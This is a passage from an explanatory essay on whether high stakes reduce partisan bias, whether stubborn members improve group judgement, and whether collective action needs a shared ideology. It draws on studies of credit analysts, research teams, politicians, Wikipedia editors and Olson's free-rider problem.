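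### Credit analysts

Professionals have training and a reputation to protect. Credit analysts at firms such as Moody's grade companies by how likely they are to repay their debts, and a lower grade raises a company's borrowing costs. Kempf and Tsoutsoura (2021), in *Partisan Professionals*, matched analysts to their party registrations and compared Democrats and Republicans rating the same company in the same quarter, so differences between companies could not explain the results.

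Analysts who did not belong to the president's party lowered ratings more often than those who did. The difference in a typical quarter was only about a hundredth of a notch (the step from one grade to the next), but because ratings seldom change, this was roughly a tenth of the average quarterly movement. The two groups also diverged sharply after the 2016 election. Share prices responded to these decisions, so companies and their owners bore some of the cost.

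Nobody can say which analysts were closer to the truth, because a company with a 2 percent risk of default will probably survive whether its rating is slightly too low or slightly too high. The difference may also come from priors, since a Republican who believes that Democratic presidents are bad for business should expect more defaults under one. But the two groups can't both have been right, and years of professional practice had not made their ratings converge. One reason may be that an analyst gets very little feedback on an error of this size. Her employer will notice if she gives a good rating to a company that collapses the next month, but not if she rates a company a hundredth of a notch too low.

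### Research teams

Some experiments suggest that scientists' politics affects how they judge evidence. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which psychologists reviewed a paper comparing student activists with other students. Half the reviewers saw a version in which the activists had higher well-being, and the other half saw an otherwise identical version in which they had lower well-being. Left-leaning psychologists rated the first version more highly. Norwegian researchers who reviewed an invented study of relations between majority and minority groups also thought its design was better when its conclusion suited the liberal left.

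Borjas and Breznau examined whether politics also affects researchers' results. They used an earlier project in which 158 researchers in 71 teams were given the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, the researchers said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, which ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

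On average, teams that favoured immigration found that it slightly increased support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it found that it slightly reduced support. The raw difference was small, at 0.033 on the researchers' measure, but grew to 0.085 after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for team size, experience and academic discipline. The adjusted difference is like moving from the 16th percentile of all the estimates to the 63rd. About two-thirds of the difference came from five choices the teams made, such as which countries to include and whether to count all immigrants or only recent arrivals. Other researchers in the project, who reviewed the methods without seeing the results, gave lower marks to teams with strong views on either side.

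This result may not be solid enough to be good evidence of ideological bias. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but found that they depended on how Borjas and Breznau had sorted teams by discipline. The analysis compared teams within the same category, so it in effect ignored the 80 estimates from four teams that were each alone in theirs. Those estimates went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to include these teams, the effect of ideology was no longer significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that they made a coding error and stand by their conclusions.

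Each side also counted how often the effect appears when the analysis changes. Borjas and Breznau found it in 88 percent of 883 versions, using a lenient standard of significance. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports that Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 versions and found no significant effect in 81. The counts differ so much because each side chose which decisions to vary. Only nine teams opposed immigration, so a few of them can change the result, and relying on this study for either conclusion would be unwise.

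Supporters of immigration may not all want the same result. A reader of the blog post pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state. A team of such libertarians would count as pro-immigration but would welcome a negative estimate.

### Politicians

A politician who misreads evidence can harm a whole city. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, tested how well 954 Danish local politicians read simple figures on user satisfaction. Some compared two schools labelled A and B, and most could tell which had the more satisfied parents. Others compared a public school with a private one, and their accuracy depended on which type of provision they preferred. Well over four in five answered correctly when the figures favoured that type, compared with around half when the figures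 favoured the other.

The figures showed which school had the more satisfied parents, so a different prior belief about private schools could not justify a wrong answer. The researchers also measured attitudes to public and private services, which are closer to ideology than party membership is. They expected politicians to rely less on these attitudes when given more evidence, but the politicians relied on them more.

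Christensen and Moynihan (2020), in *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information*, tried another remedy: telling some people that they would have to justify their assessment. Danish politicians who were told this relied more on their attitudes and less on the figures, so they made more mistakes. The politicians resisted this kind of correction more than the general public did.

The result makes sense if politicians hear a request to justify an answer as a request to defend their position. Defending positions is part of their job, and Little and Nunnari found that even ordinary people read information differently once they know which side they have to argue for. The result also fits Caplan's theory better than it first seems to, because a councillor can do more harm than a voter but doesn't necessarily have more reason to be accurate. If a council closes the better school, the harm falls on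 the pupils. A councillor may lose her party's support if she admits that the figures favour the other side, but she may lose nothing if she misreads them in her party's favour.

### Does the prediction hold?

Most of these studies don't vary the price of a mistake. They show that partisan differences exist where a lot is at stake, but we would need to know how the same people judge when nothing is at stake to tell whether the bias has shrunk. Only the payment experiments make that comparison properly, and there the stakes were a dollar or two. The studies also differ in who had to pay for a mistake:

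| Who made the judgement | Who bore the cost of a mistake | Was the right answer known? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | Themselves, up to $2 a question | Yes | Party |
| Investors | Themselves | No | Party, inferred from local donations |
| People offered a vaccine | Themselves, and those they might infect | Largely | Party registration |
| Credit analysts | Mostly companies and their investors | No | Party registration |
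| Research teams | Hardly anyone | No | Attitude to immigration |
| Politicians | In office, mostly the public | Yes | Attitude to public and private services |

Caplan is right that people usually give less partisan answers when being wrong has consequences for them. Older Republicans, who were at greater risk, were also more willing to be vaccinated than younger ones. But the effect is smaller than his surgeon example suggests. Payments and similar methods remove about a quarter of the gap between the parties on average, and some people kept their partisan beliefs even when their savings or lives were at risk. These results don't refute his theory, which doesn't specify how quickly bias should fall as the stakes rise. They do suggest that much political error is sincere, and that people don't persist in it only because being wrong has little effect on them.

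High stakes are therefore most likely to improve decisions when the person who makes the mistake also bears the consequences and has some reason to suspect that she is wrong. If Nora puts her savings into a building firm, she has a good reason to check how rent caps affect building. But if everyone she trusts has told her that rent caps do no harm, she may see nothing to check. And if she sits on the council and votes on other people's rents, she doesn't have that financial reason to check, even if her vote affects many tenants.

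The evidence is more about party than ideology. In the three studies where people risked their own money or health, the data showed only which party each person supported or probably supported, so party loyalty might explain all the findings. The two studies that measured political attitudes looked at researchers and politicians, who had little to lose.

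## Whether committed individuals can make a group judge better

A Danish councillor who misreads the figures on two schools has only one vote, and councillors from another party may have misread them in the opposite direction. If they argue before voting, they may reach a better answer than any of them would alone. Some philosophers and psychologists go further and think a group can benefit from members who are more stubborn than the evidence justifies. Such people keep studying an unpopular option after everyone else would have dropped it and look harder for flaws in rival views. Even Karl Popper, who wanted reformers to learn from experience, thought science needed "a limited amount of dogmatism", because scientists can't properly test a new theory unless somebody defends the old one.

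### Reasoning as argument

*Why do humans reason?* (Mercier and Sperber, 2011) argues that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade each other and judge each other's arguments. If so, we should expect people to look for reasons on their own side, since reasons against their view won't help them persuade anyone. People who disagree can also divide the work, with each making the best case for one answer while the others look for its flaws.

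Their most striking evidence comes from a card puzzle. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards you must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The right answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but the 4 can't break the rule whatever is behind it. About 10 percent of people solve the puzzle alone, but groups that discussed it had a success rate of 80 percent.

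Having one clever member doesn't fully explain this. If one person in ten can solve the puzzle, only about 41 percent of groups of five will include such a person (1 − 0.9⁵). In many of the other groups, members probably found the answer by correcting each other's partial solutions. Mercier and Sperber add that, according to transcripts, most participants changed their minds only when someone convinced them their first answer was wrong.

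But anyone can check the answer to this puzzle once they have heard the explanation, and few answers to political questions can be checked that way. Mercier (2016), in *The Argumentative Theory*, reports that discussion also improved political and economic forecasts, medical diagnoses and judicial decisions, though by much less. He adds that participants must share some incentive, such as a wish to be right, and councillors who only want to win the vote may not share one.

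Another difficulty is that Mercier thinks people judge other people's arguments fairly, while Taber and Lodge's students rated opposing arguments as weaker. He replies that readers in such experiments think of objections that nobody answers, whereas in a conversation the other person can answer them.

The syllogism scores from Keller and colleagues give a rough idea of how much an opponent might help a group catch flawed arguments. Very liberal people caught 40 percent of the invalid arguments for liberal conclusions, and very conservative people caught 59 percent. If two people check such an argument independently, at least one will notice the flaw 64 percent of the time when both are very liberal, and 75 percent of the time when one is very liberal and the other very conservative. The conservative will also reject more of the valid arguments, so the pair still has to discuss the argument.

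### Zollman's scientists

Stubborn members can also affect which evidence a group collects. The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrates this with the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a respected study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the stomach, but it used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers stopped looking for a bacterial cause, and about thirty years passed before Robin Warren and Barry Marshall persuaded doctors that bacteria cause most ulcers. Nobody had behaved unreasonably, but the field might have found the answer sooner if more researchers had refused to believe the study.

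In 2010 Zollman published a model of this problem in which scientists choose between two treatments without knowing which is better. In each round, every scientist uses the treatment she currently thinks is better, sees how many patients recover, and shares the result with her contacts. They all update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Nobody tests the other treatment just to learn more about it.

In one run with small numbers, three doctors, Ada, Ben and Cleo, see all of each other's results. The old treatment cures 50 percent of patients and the new one 60 percent, but the doctors don't know this. Each doctor's starting belief works like a memory of earlier patients. All three begin as if they had seen the old treatment cure 2 of 4 patients. Ada begins as if she had seen the new treatment cure 3 of 5, and Ben and Cleo as if they had seen it cure 2 of 5.

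In the first round, Ada therefore gives the new treatment to ten patients, while Ben and Cleo each give the old one to ten. Ada is unlucky, and only three of her patients recover. A result that bad happens about one time in 18. The old treatment cures ten of its twenty patients. The doctors then add these results to their starting beliefs. The table shows their new estimates, and what they would have been if the doctors' starting beliefs had been ten times as strong (for Ada, 30 cures out of 50).

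| Starting beliefs | Old treatment, all three doctors | New treatment, Ada | New treatment, Ben and Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 12 of 24 (50%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Ten times as strong | 30 of 60 (50%) | 33 of 60 (55%) | 23 of 60 (38%) |

With weak starting beliefs, Ada switches to the old treatment in the second round. All three now use it, so they learn nothing more about the new one. They will stay with the worse treatment unless its results are so bad that Ada's estimate for it falls below 40 percent, which is unlikely.

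If Ada starts with strong beliefs, she keeps using the new treatment. If it then cures six patients in ten, its usual rate, Ben and Cleo's estimate for it will pass 50 percent after eight more rounds, and all three will be using the better treatment. Ada's stubbornness helps because she keeps producing evidence and her colleagues are still open to persuasion.

Zollman's simulations used a much harder problem, with success rates of 50 and 49.9 percent and 1,000 patients per experiment. When starting beliefs were weak, groups did better if each scientist saw only two colleagues' results, because one misleading experiment couldn't discourage everybody. Groups with very strong starting beliefs did better if everyone saw all the results. If they shared little, they often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

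"Very strong" is relative here. In one set of simulations, the average starting belief about a treatment carried about as much weight as seven experiments. A scientist with a belief that strong would be slow to change her mind, but enough evidence could still persuade her.

### When confirmation bias helps and when it harms

The philosophers Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor added confirmation bias to this kind of model. Their scientists always believe their own results but sometimes ignore a colleague's:

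chance of accepting a result = (how probable she thought that result was)ᵗ

The exponent t measures intolerance. If t is 0, she accepts every result. If she thought a result had a 5 percent chance of occurring, she accepts it 22 percent of the time when t is 0.5 and 5 percent of the time when t is 1.

With this rule, groups always agreed eventually, and more biased groups agreed on the better option more often. As in Zollman's model, the bias stopped them from giving up on that option too soon. But it also delayed agreement, sometimes greatly, and in medicine some patients would get the worse treatment in the meantime. The bias made little difference when the problem was easy because the group was large, there was plenty of data, or one option was much better than the other.

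Gabriel and O'Connor also tested a stricter rule, under which scientists ignored every result they considered too improbable. Groups could then split permanently into camps that no longer learned from each other. A little of this bias did no harm and sometimes helped slightly, but more of it left fewer scientists with true beliefs. *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning* (2026), a chapter on the same work, describes this as a trade-off. The most important difference between the two rules is whether scientists always have some chance of accepting an unwelcome result.

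Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk (2024), in *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents*, found something similar with a different model of learning. Simulated agents that gave confirming results three times as much weight as disconfirming ones usually earned more than unbiased agents. The main exception was groups of fewer than four choosing between options that paid off 90 and 70 percent of the time. This may be because the worse option still paid off often enough to reinforce an agent's choice of it. Stronger bias helped only in larger groups.

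Encouraging bias on the strength of these models would be risky. In a talk about another model, Zollman reported that small changes in who communicates with whom can turn a biased community's performance from excellent to abysmal, and real groups can rarely tell which version of a model they resemble. Groups can also keep several options under consideration in other ways. In *Better than Best*, simulated groups did better when members switched to a randomly chosen solution that improved on their own than when they all copied the best one. A research funder can pay for studies of both treatments without asking anyone to be stubborn.

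### Politically mixed teams on Wikipedia

In *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) studied real collaborations on about 230,000 English Wikipedia articles about politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics by comparing how much text the editor had added to articles on American liberalism and on American conservatism. Scores ran from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), and people who had made only minor edits stayed near 0. A team's polarisation was the variance of its members' scores. Software trained on human ratings graded the articles on a six-level scale.

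More polarised teams had better articles on all three subjects. An increase of 1 in the variance of a team's scores multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for political articles and about 2 for the others. That is a large increase, equal to the difference between a team whose members all have the same score and a team split evenly between −1 and +1. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. By the same estimates, an increase of that size would raise the odds by about 12 percent for political articles and 3 percent for the others. A political article with a 50 percent chance of reaching a given grade would then have a 53 percent chance.

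The editors' discussions fitted Mercier and Sperber's account. Polarised teams argued more but covered fewer topics, were less abusive, and cited Wikipedia's rules more often. One editor remembered an intense conflict over a page related to homosexuality, but thought it had improved the article.

Several other things could explain the result. Editors choose what they work on, so good articles may attract committed people from both sides, or people willing to work with opponents may be better editors. An editor also gets a score far from 0 only by writing a lot about politics, so a polarised team has more people who do that. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the length of the article, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' average experience, but this may not rule out these explanations. Their measure of editors' politics was also rough, with a correlation of only .35 with party identification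 among 28 Americans who gave usable answers to a survey. The software graded how good an article looked and didn't check whether it was true.

*Collective wisdom in polarized groups* suggests that the benefit may not carry over to other settings. Its model and experiments indicate that polarisation can make a group wiser or less wise, depending on how people on each side express and respond to what they know.

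### Licon's invisible hand

In *The invisible hand of partisan irrationality*, the philosopher Jimmy Licon (2024) argues that irrational partisans can benefit society in another way. He starts from Caplan's point that holding a false political belief does the individual almost no harm, so partisans can use politics to look good to their own side. Suppose a few sincere people say that employers should hire women on equal terms. Others join in because it improves their reputation, and their public praise and blame show everybody else that the norm has changed. People who privately agreed but were afraid to speak can now act on their beliefs.

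Licon makes a similar argument about excuses. In his example, Sheri doesn't want to give money to a homeless man. She tells a friend, and sincerely believes, that she is refusing because an effective charity would use the money better. When the friend finds such a charity, Sheri has to give to it or look like a hypocrite.

Licon says the costs of all this probably exceed the benefits. The argument also has a gap, because people seeking approval will spread whatever norm their side rewards, including a cruel one. The result is progress only if the sincere people at the start are right. Even then, the group improves its behaviour without getting better at weighing evidence.

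### A group with only one ideology

Stubborn members can improve a group's judgement only if the group has people who start on opposed sides, evidence both sides see, members who eventually change their minds, and a fair way to decide. Wikipedia meets these conditions unusually well. Opponents must share a single article on each topic, and both sides can appeal to the same rules. James Evans, one of the researchers, told UChicago News that without such rules an online community can become toxic, with shorter conversations and less collaboration.

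Now suppose Nora joins a tenants' group in which everyone believes that rent caps work. Members may argue fiercely about slogans and tactics, but nobody argues that caps reduce building, and nobody has much reason to look for flaws in a weak study that favours caps. According to Mercier and Sperber, discussion in such a group tends to harden its opinions, because members hear new arguments for their view and nobody tests those arguments.

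Stubbornness doesn't help here either. If Ada had shared Ben and Cleo's doubts about the new treatment, nobody would have tried it, and stronger doubts would have made them even less likely to try it later. The group may also fail to share evidence with outsiders. *Scientific Polarization* (2017) models scientists who give less weight to results from colleagues who disagree with them. A little of this distrust did no harm, but a lot split the community. Fair voting rules won't help the tenants' group much if all its members have read the same three articles.

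Some evidence from real groups supports the same conclusion. Wikipedia articles had lower grades when their editors leaned to one side on average. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), a comparison of Wikipedia's Serbo-Croatian editions, discusses political division among the Serbian edition's editors as one of that edition's strengths. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026), an experiment on estimating from evidence, found that people in groups with a stronger shared bias made larger errors and earned less, even after adjusting for their own bias. That bias wasn't political, but a shared ideology could plausibly have the same effect.

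A one-sided group can still be useful to a wider public. If the tenants' group makes the best case for rent caps, the landlords' association makes the best case against them, and the council listens to both, the council may decide better than if neither group existed. But the tenants' group itself may be as wrong as before.

### Why a useful belief can still be irrational

Ada's strong belief led her colleagues to the better treatment, but it was justified only if she had evidence as strong as results from fifty earlier patients. If she just liked the idea, she was too confident and was lucky that the new treatment was better. If it had been worse, her persistence would have harmed her patients. The philosopher Uwe Peters similarly argues that scientists who set out to confirm a favoured conclusion can make science as a whole more reliable, even when this harms their own thinking.

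A belief's benefit to the group can't justify it, because the benefit isn't evidence that the belief is true. If Nora learns that councils decide better when some members overrate rent caps, she has still learned nothing about rents. Being stubborn may be instrumentally rational for her if she cares about the council's decisions and knows that no one else on it defends caps. But people don't seem to choose their biases this carefully. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) notes that studies don't always find that people's confirmation bias depends on what their situation rewards.

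The group also needs someone to test the unpopular option more than someone to believe in it. Ada could have said that the new treatment was probably worse but that they would learn a lot from ten more patients. Nora could vote for a trial of rent caps, or offer to argue for them in a debate, while thinking that they will probably fail. A sincere believer might work harder at it, and Shi and colleagues suggest that neutral people may not have the patience for long disputes on Wikipedia. Little and Nunnari found that arguing a case can change how a person reads the evidence, so Nora should write down what she expects from the trial before she starts arguing for the caps.

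## Why people might need an ideology to act together

Nora's tenants' group could be right about rent caps and still fail, because it needs people to knock on doors, march and perhaps withhold rent. Many activists think people won't do these things together unless they share an ideology. Buchanan notes that politically active people in the global South often say openly that they have an ideology and regard it as an asset. The constitution of the Indian National Congress, one of India's main parties, mentions "ideological training". If these activists are right, an ideology might be worth having even if it makes people worse at judging evidence.

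### Four different claims

Someone who says that movements need an ideology could mean any of these claims:

| Claim | What it means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | People can't mobilise unless they share an ideology | A movement whose members shared none |
| Sufficient | People who share an ideology will mobilise | People who shared one and stayed at home |
| Helpful | Sharing an ideology makes people more likely to mobilise | Groups with an ideology mobilising no more often than similar groups without one |
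| Merely present | Movements have ideologies but would have mobilised anyway | Movements collapsing when their members lose faith in the ideology |

The fact that a movement had an ideology does not show that it needed one. Some definitions encourage people to assume that it did. Colin Beck (2013), in an encyclopedia entry on ideology in social movements, writes that a mobilisation without an ideology to express its beliefs and goals would be hard to describe as a movement at all. On that definition, every movement has an ideology, whatever brought its members together.

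Suppose the boiler in a block of flats breaks in January, and forty tenants withhold their rent until the landlord repairs it. They all think their flats are too cold and landlords should mend boilers. If those beliefs count as an ideology, then people trivially need an ideology to act together, because people with no shared complaint or aim have no reason to do so. But the tenants don't need to share any beliefs about how society works. One might want to abolish private landlords, another might be a landlord in a different town, and a third might never think about politics.

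A substantive version of the claim is that people can't act together without a shared picture of society that goes well beyond their complaint. That is too strong as a general rule, since neighbours who disagree about politics sometimes act together. It is more plausible when the action is large, dangerous or long and the people involved have few other ways to recruit each other.

### Olson's free-rider problem

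In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group won't usually work for their common interest, even if they all agree on what it is and how to achieve it. If tenants win a new rent law, it protects those who stayed at home as well as those who campaigned.

Suppose a city has 100,000 tenants and the law would be worth $1,000 to each of them. Joining the campaign costs a tenant $50 in time and lost wages, and there is a one in 100,000 chance that her help will decide the result. Then:

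expected gain from the victory = 1/100,000 × $1,000 = $0.01

She would spend $50 to gain a cent, so she stays at home. Every other tenant can do the same calculation, so nobody joins and the law fails. If they had all joined and won, each would have been $950 better off. Olson quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that most English people of his time would have voted to bring back the exiled Stuart kings, but wouldn't have given twenty shillings to make it happen.

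Persuading tenants that the law is more valuable than they thought will hardly help, because each would have to value it at $5 million before a one in 100,000 chance of securing it was worth $50. Olson thought people might value a goal that highly in utopian movements, whose followers expect benefits so large that even a tiny increase in the chance of success seems worth a sacrifice.

An ideology could also work by making people feel that they ought to take part. If a tenant would feel proud of joining, or guilty about staying at home, and this feeling is worth $60 to her, she gains by joining, and so does everyone else who feels the same way. But other rewards of the same size have the same effect:

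| What depends on whether she joins | Her net gain from joining |
|---|---|
| Only the chance of deciding the result | −$49.99 |
| A moral feeling worth $60 | +$10.01 |
| A payment of $60 | +$10.01 |
| A $60 fine for staying at home | +$10.01 |
| Her friends' regard, worth $60 to her | +$10.01 |

Olson called such rewards and penalties selective incentives because they depend on whether a person helps. He pointed out that moral feelings must also depend on this to motivate people. If the tenants who joined felt as guilty as the ones who stayed at home, guilt would give nobody a reason to join.

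In this model, an ideology is one of several remedies, and ordinary concern for other people is another. If a tenant cares about each other tenant's gain only a twentieth as much as her own, the law is worth about $5 million to her, which is just enough to make her join. She can care about her neighbours without an ideology, but she may need something more to care about 100,000 strangers. An ideology that describes them all as "us" could provide it.

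The remedies also have different requirements. Payments require money, and fines require the power to collect them. Olson thought the approval of friends worked mainly in groups small enough for members to know each other, or in large organisations built out of such groups. People who feel morally obliged to take part don't need to be paid or monitored. A large movement of poor people who don't know each other may therefore have few alternatives to a shared moral commitment. But somebody has to spread that commitment first, and Olson noted that a group can't usually pay for propaganda until it has organised.

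He supported his argument with the example of taxes. Modern states can appeal to patriotism, a common culture and often a national ideology, yet no major one has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions. This is good evidence that ideology isn't enough to get most people to pay a large sum every year, but weaker evidence that it isn't enough to get them to join a march for one afternoon.

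The sociologists Bruce Fireman and William Gamson argue in *Utilitarian Logic in the Resource Mobilization Perspective* (1977) that Olson misunderstood what organisers do. If he were right, they argue, organisers should advertise personal benefits and say little about their programme. They would also usually lose, because their opponents could offer larger rewards and threaten worse penalties. When workers were founding the first big American unions, for example, employers could promote loyal workers, fire union members and hire thugs. Fireman and Gamson think organisers more often succeed by building solidarity and making people aware of their common interests.

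Olson could reply that solidarity is itself a selective incentive, because a worker who crosses a picket line loses her friends' respect. But if he counts every motive as an incentive, his theory no longer rules anything out. Olson himself wrote that a theory which treats all action as rational can't be refuted. Fireman and Gamson's argument isn't quite a defence of ideology, since workers may be loyal to each other because they have spent ten years on the same shift.

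### The assurance problem

People who are willing to take part in collective action may still hold back because they doubt that others will. This assurance problem differs from free riding, because a free rider would rather stay home even if everyone else took part. Barrett (2023), in *Ideology Critique and Game Theory*, illustrates the difference with a revolt, but it also arises in less dramatic cases.

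Suppose Nora values taking part in a banned march at $60. Marching would cost her $20 in a large crowd but $200 in a small one, where the police could arrest everybody. She therefore gains $40 if the crowd is large and loses $140 if it is small, so she should go only if she is at least 78 percent sure of a large crowd. If all the tenants are in her position, they may all march or all stay at home. Either outcome is stable, because nobody would gain by being the only one to switch.

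This problem can be solved without paying Nora, as long as she has a reason to expect that others will come. Buchanan argues that a shared ideology can give her that reason, because if she knows that many others hold it and how strongly it motivates them, she can be more confident that they will come. Organisers can also reassure her by collecting pledges. Barrett credits carefully planned pledges with helping communities to give up foot-binding and female genital mutilation, which families had been afraid to abandon alone. A shared ideology may not be enough, because even a thousand committed tenants could all stay at home if each doubts that the others will come.

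A few people who will act regardless of what others do can make a large difference. Suppose one of ten tenants will start a rent strike alone, a second will join once one person is striking, a third once two are, and so on. All ten end up on strike. If the first tenant will strike only after someone else does, nobody strikes, although the other nine are as willing as before. An ideology might therefore be crucial for the person who starts the strike and unimportant for everyone else, though even the first person could be acting out of anger at the landlord rather than ideology.

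Olson observed that small conspiratorial groups had carried out the Marxist revolutions by taking advantage of weak governments, and that they had drawn on Lenin, whose theory relied on a disciplined, self-sacrificing minority. A movement's organisers may need an ideology even if the crowds who follow them do not.

### Why oppressed people seldom revolt

Oppressed people usually outnumber their rulers, so it is puzzling that they seldom revolt. Marxists have traditionally argued that ideology leads the oppressed to accept their rulers' authority against their own interests. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, lists some of this theory's many critics, from 1978 to 2022, and admits that taking it up again may seem pointless.

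In one of those attacks, *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, the philosopher Michael Rosen says there is no good evidence that societies generally produce the beliefs they need to survive. He compares the oppressed to hostages held by a lone gunman. They may all know that together they could overpower him, but they can't find a way to act at the same moment, so they obey him without thinking he has any right to give orders.

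Heath (2000) made a similar argument in *Ideology, Irrationality and Collectively Self‐defeating Behavior*. In a passage Barrett quotes, Heath wrote that recognising a bad outcome "does not change the incentives" that lead each person to contribute to it. If so, convincing people that they are oppressed won't make them revolt, just as convincing Olson's tenants that they need a rent law won't make them campaign for it.

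Buchanan accepts that some revolts don't happen for this reason. But he points out that people face a free-rider or assurance problem only if they are considering revolt, and that an ideology can keep them from considering it. A servant who thinks God made her to serve isn't waiting for assurance that other servants will rebel. An ideology can present the social order as natural, as ideologies that support caste do. It can also hide injustice, for example by blaming poor people for their poverty, or convince people that they are powerless.

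This shows that the sceptics haven't made ideology redundant, but not how often ideology is the explanation. *Ideology vs. Collective Action* argues that neither side can win the debate outright and that we should decide case by case. What people say in private would be useful evidence. Rosen's explanation is more likely if nearly everyone privately condemns the regime and still obeys it, while Buchanan's is more likely if they defend it even among friends they trust.

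The belief that revolt is hopeless is harder to classify. If nobody expects anyone else to revolt, each person faces an assurance problem and is right to think that she would lose by revolting. But people can also overestimate the regime. Suppose they would each value standing with others in a revolt at $60 but think it would cost them $100 each even if everybody joined, because they believe the army is stronger than it is. They will all stay at home. If they learn that the real cost would be $40, they will be willing to revolt as long as others do. Barrett uses this kind of case to show that correcting a false belief can turn an insoluble free-rider problem into an assurance problem, which people can solve by communicating.

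Rosen also asks why people who lose from a social order would accept ideas that serve its rulers. A common answer is that the rulers control schools, churches and newspapers. Kogelmann, in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, finds this answer seriously flawed and suggests that believing the rulers' ideology may be good for the oppressed. A servant who can't leave might be less miserable if she thinks her position is natural. Her belief would then be instrumentally rational for her, even though it would make change harder for servants as a group.

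Buchanan concludes that people who want to overturn an order supported by one ideology may find a counter-ideology "indispensable". He thinks information alone, such as the fact that the regime is weak, may not move people unless it is part of a larger set of beliefs and loyalties. He may be right, but his own examples show that events alone can sometimes move people. Revolutionaries have attacked policemen and officials largely to show that the regime could be hurt, which people can understand without a doctrine. He also cites historians who treated ideology as a cause of the French and Russian revolutions, but ideology could have helped cause them without being indispensable.

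### Does moral commitment explain why people join?

Buchanan then argues that an ideology can solve collective action problems for people who do consider revolt. Some moral reasons rule out other reasons. A woman who has promised to look after a friend's child, for example, doesn't weigh the promise against each better offer for the evening. Similarly, a revolutionary may think her duty to fight means she shouldn't ask whether fighting is worth her while or whether others will do their share. If she does ask, her duty may still outweigh these concerns. Buchanan takes an example from the French writer Georges Sorel, who described a revolutionary soldier dying with a smile as his comrades stepped over his body to break through the enemy's defences.

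This risks redescribing participation without explaining it. If our only evidence that the soldier was committed is that he fought, then saying that he fought because he was committed adds nothing. Olson avoided moral explanations partly because he thought it impossible to prove what had motivated a particular person. To explain why people join, researchers have to measure commitment beforehand and check whether committed people join more often than otherwise similar people.

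They could also look at what happens when joining becomes more costly. A tenant who values her duty at $60 will join if it costs her $50 but not if it costs $70, while a tenant who refuses to calculate will join in both cases. If numbers fall steadily as the fines for protesting rise, most people were probably weighing the cost. If a core of members stays whatever the fine, they may have the kind of reason Buchanan describes. But the test can't rule out that they simply value their duty very highly, since someone who values hers at $10,000 would also ignore every ordinary fine.

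Buchanan cites laboratory experiments in which moral motivation helps people cooperate. This supports his claim that people don't always reason like Olson's tenants. But players can contribute fairly to a common fund without agreeing about capitalism or the monarchy, so the experiments are better evidence for the power of moral norms, such as doing one's share, than of ideologies.

His account of revolutionary violence also suggests that ideology is often insufficient. He imagines a Vietnamese village in 1968 where the Vietcong threaten to kill everyone unless some of the young men join them. The next day, American soldiers threaten to destroy the village if anyone helps the Vietcong. He says leaders resort to such threats when they think their ideology isn't persuasive or widespread enough to bring people in. Ideology may well help explain, as he thinks it can, why the leaders on both sides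 are willing to be so brutal, but the young men in his example join because they are afraid.

### Diagnosis, remedy and coordination

People who all want to act may still disagree about what to do. Suppose rents rise sharply in a block of ninety flats, and the landlord would give in if sixty tenants withheld their rent. Thirty tenants blame his greed and withhold their rent. Another thirty blame planning rules and organise a petition for more building, while the rest blame the council and picket the town hall. All ninety have acted, but too few have withheld their rent for the landlord to give in. A shared ideology might have led them to blame the same cause and choose the same remedy.

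Sociologists study this as framing, which means presenting a situation so that people see it in a particular way. David Snow and Robert Benford, who did much to develop the idea, argued that organisers have to diagnose a problem, propose a remedy and give people a reason to act. According to Beck, frames work best when they fit what people already believe, and some are broad enough for many movements to use. The language of civil rights, for example, spread from the struggle over race to those of other groups.

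Frames often draw on an ideology, but the tenants could frame a broken boiler as a breach of contract without one. Beck notes that some critics think research on framing merely describes how people use ideology strategically. Whether or not they are right, this research doesn't show that people need an ideology to coordinate. The ninety tenants could also have coordinated by holding a vote or following a neighbour who had won a rent dispute before.

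### Shared values or biased beliefs?

None of these functions obviously requires people to resist evidence. The belief that tenants should support each other is a value, so no study of rents could refute it. Someone can hold it firmly and still change her mind about rent caps. Diagnoses and remedies do depend on factual beliefs, but tenants can act together on shared beliefs even if those beliefs are false, in which case their actions may not help them.

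Biased beliefs can motivate people, though. One of Olson's tenants would join without any moral reward if she thought she had at least a 5 percent chance of deciding the result, which is 5,000 times her actual chance. She might also join if she thought the new law would create a perfect society. Unlike these beliefs, optimism about turnout can be self-fulfilling. If every tenant is 90 percent sure that the march will be large, they will all come and make it large.

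Bias may also keep a movement going after a defeat. Members who weigh every setback fairly might leave just before they would have won, and the mechanisms that shield an ideology from evidence could keep them from leaving. But Buchanan thinks the same mechanisms also make beliefs more extreme and so contribute to the violence of revolutions. They could also make it harder for members to notice that their tactics are failing. The tenants could get much of the benefit more safely by promising each other to campaign for a year and then look at the results.

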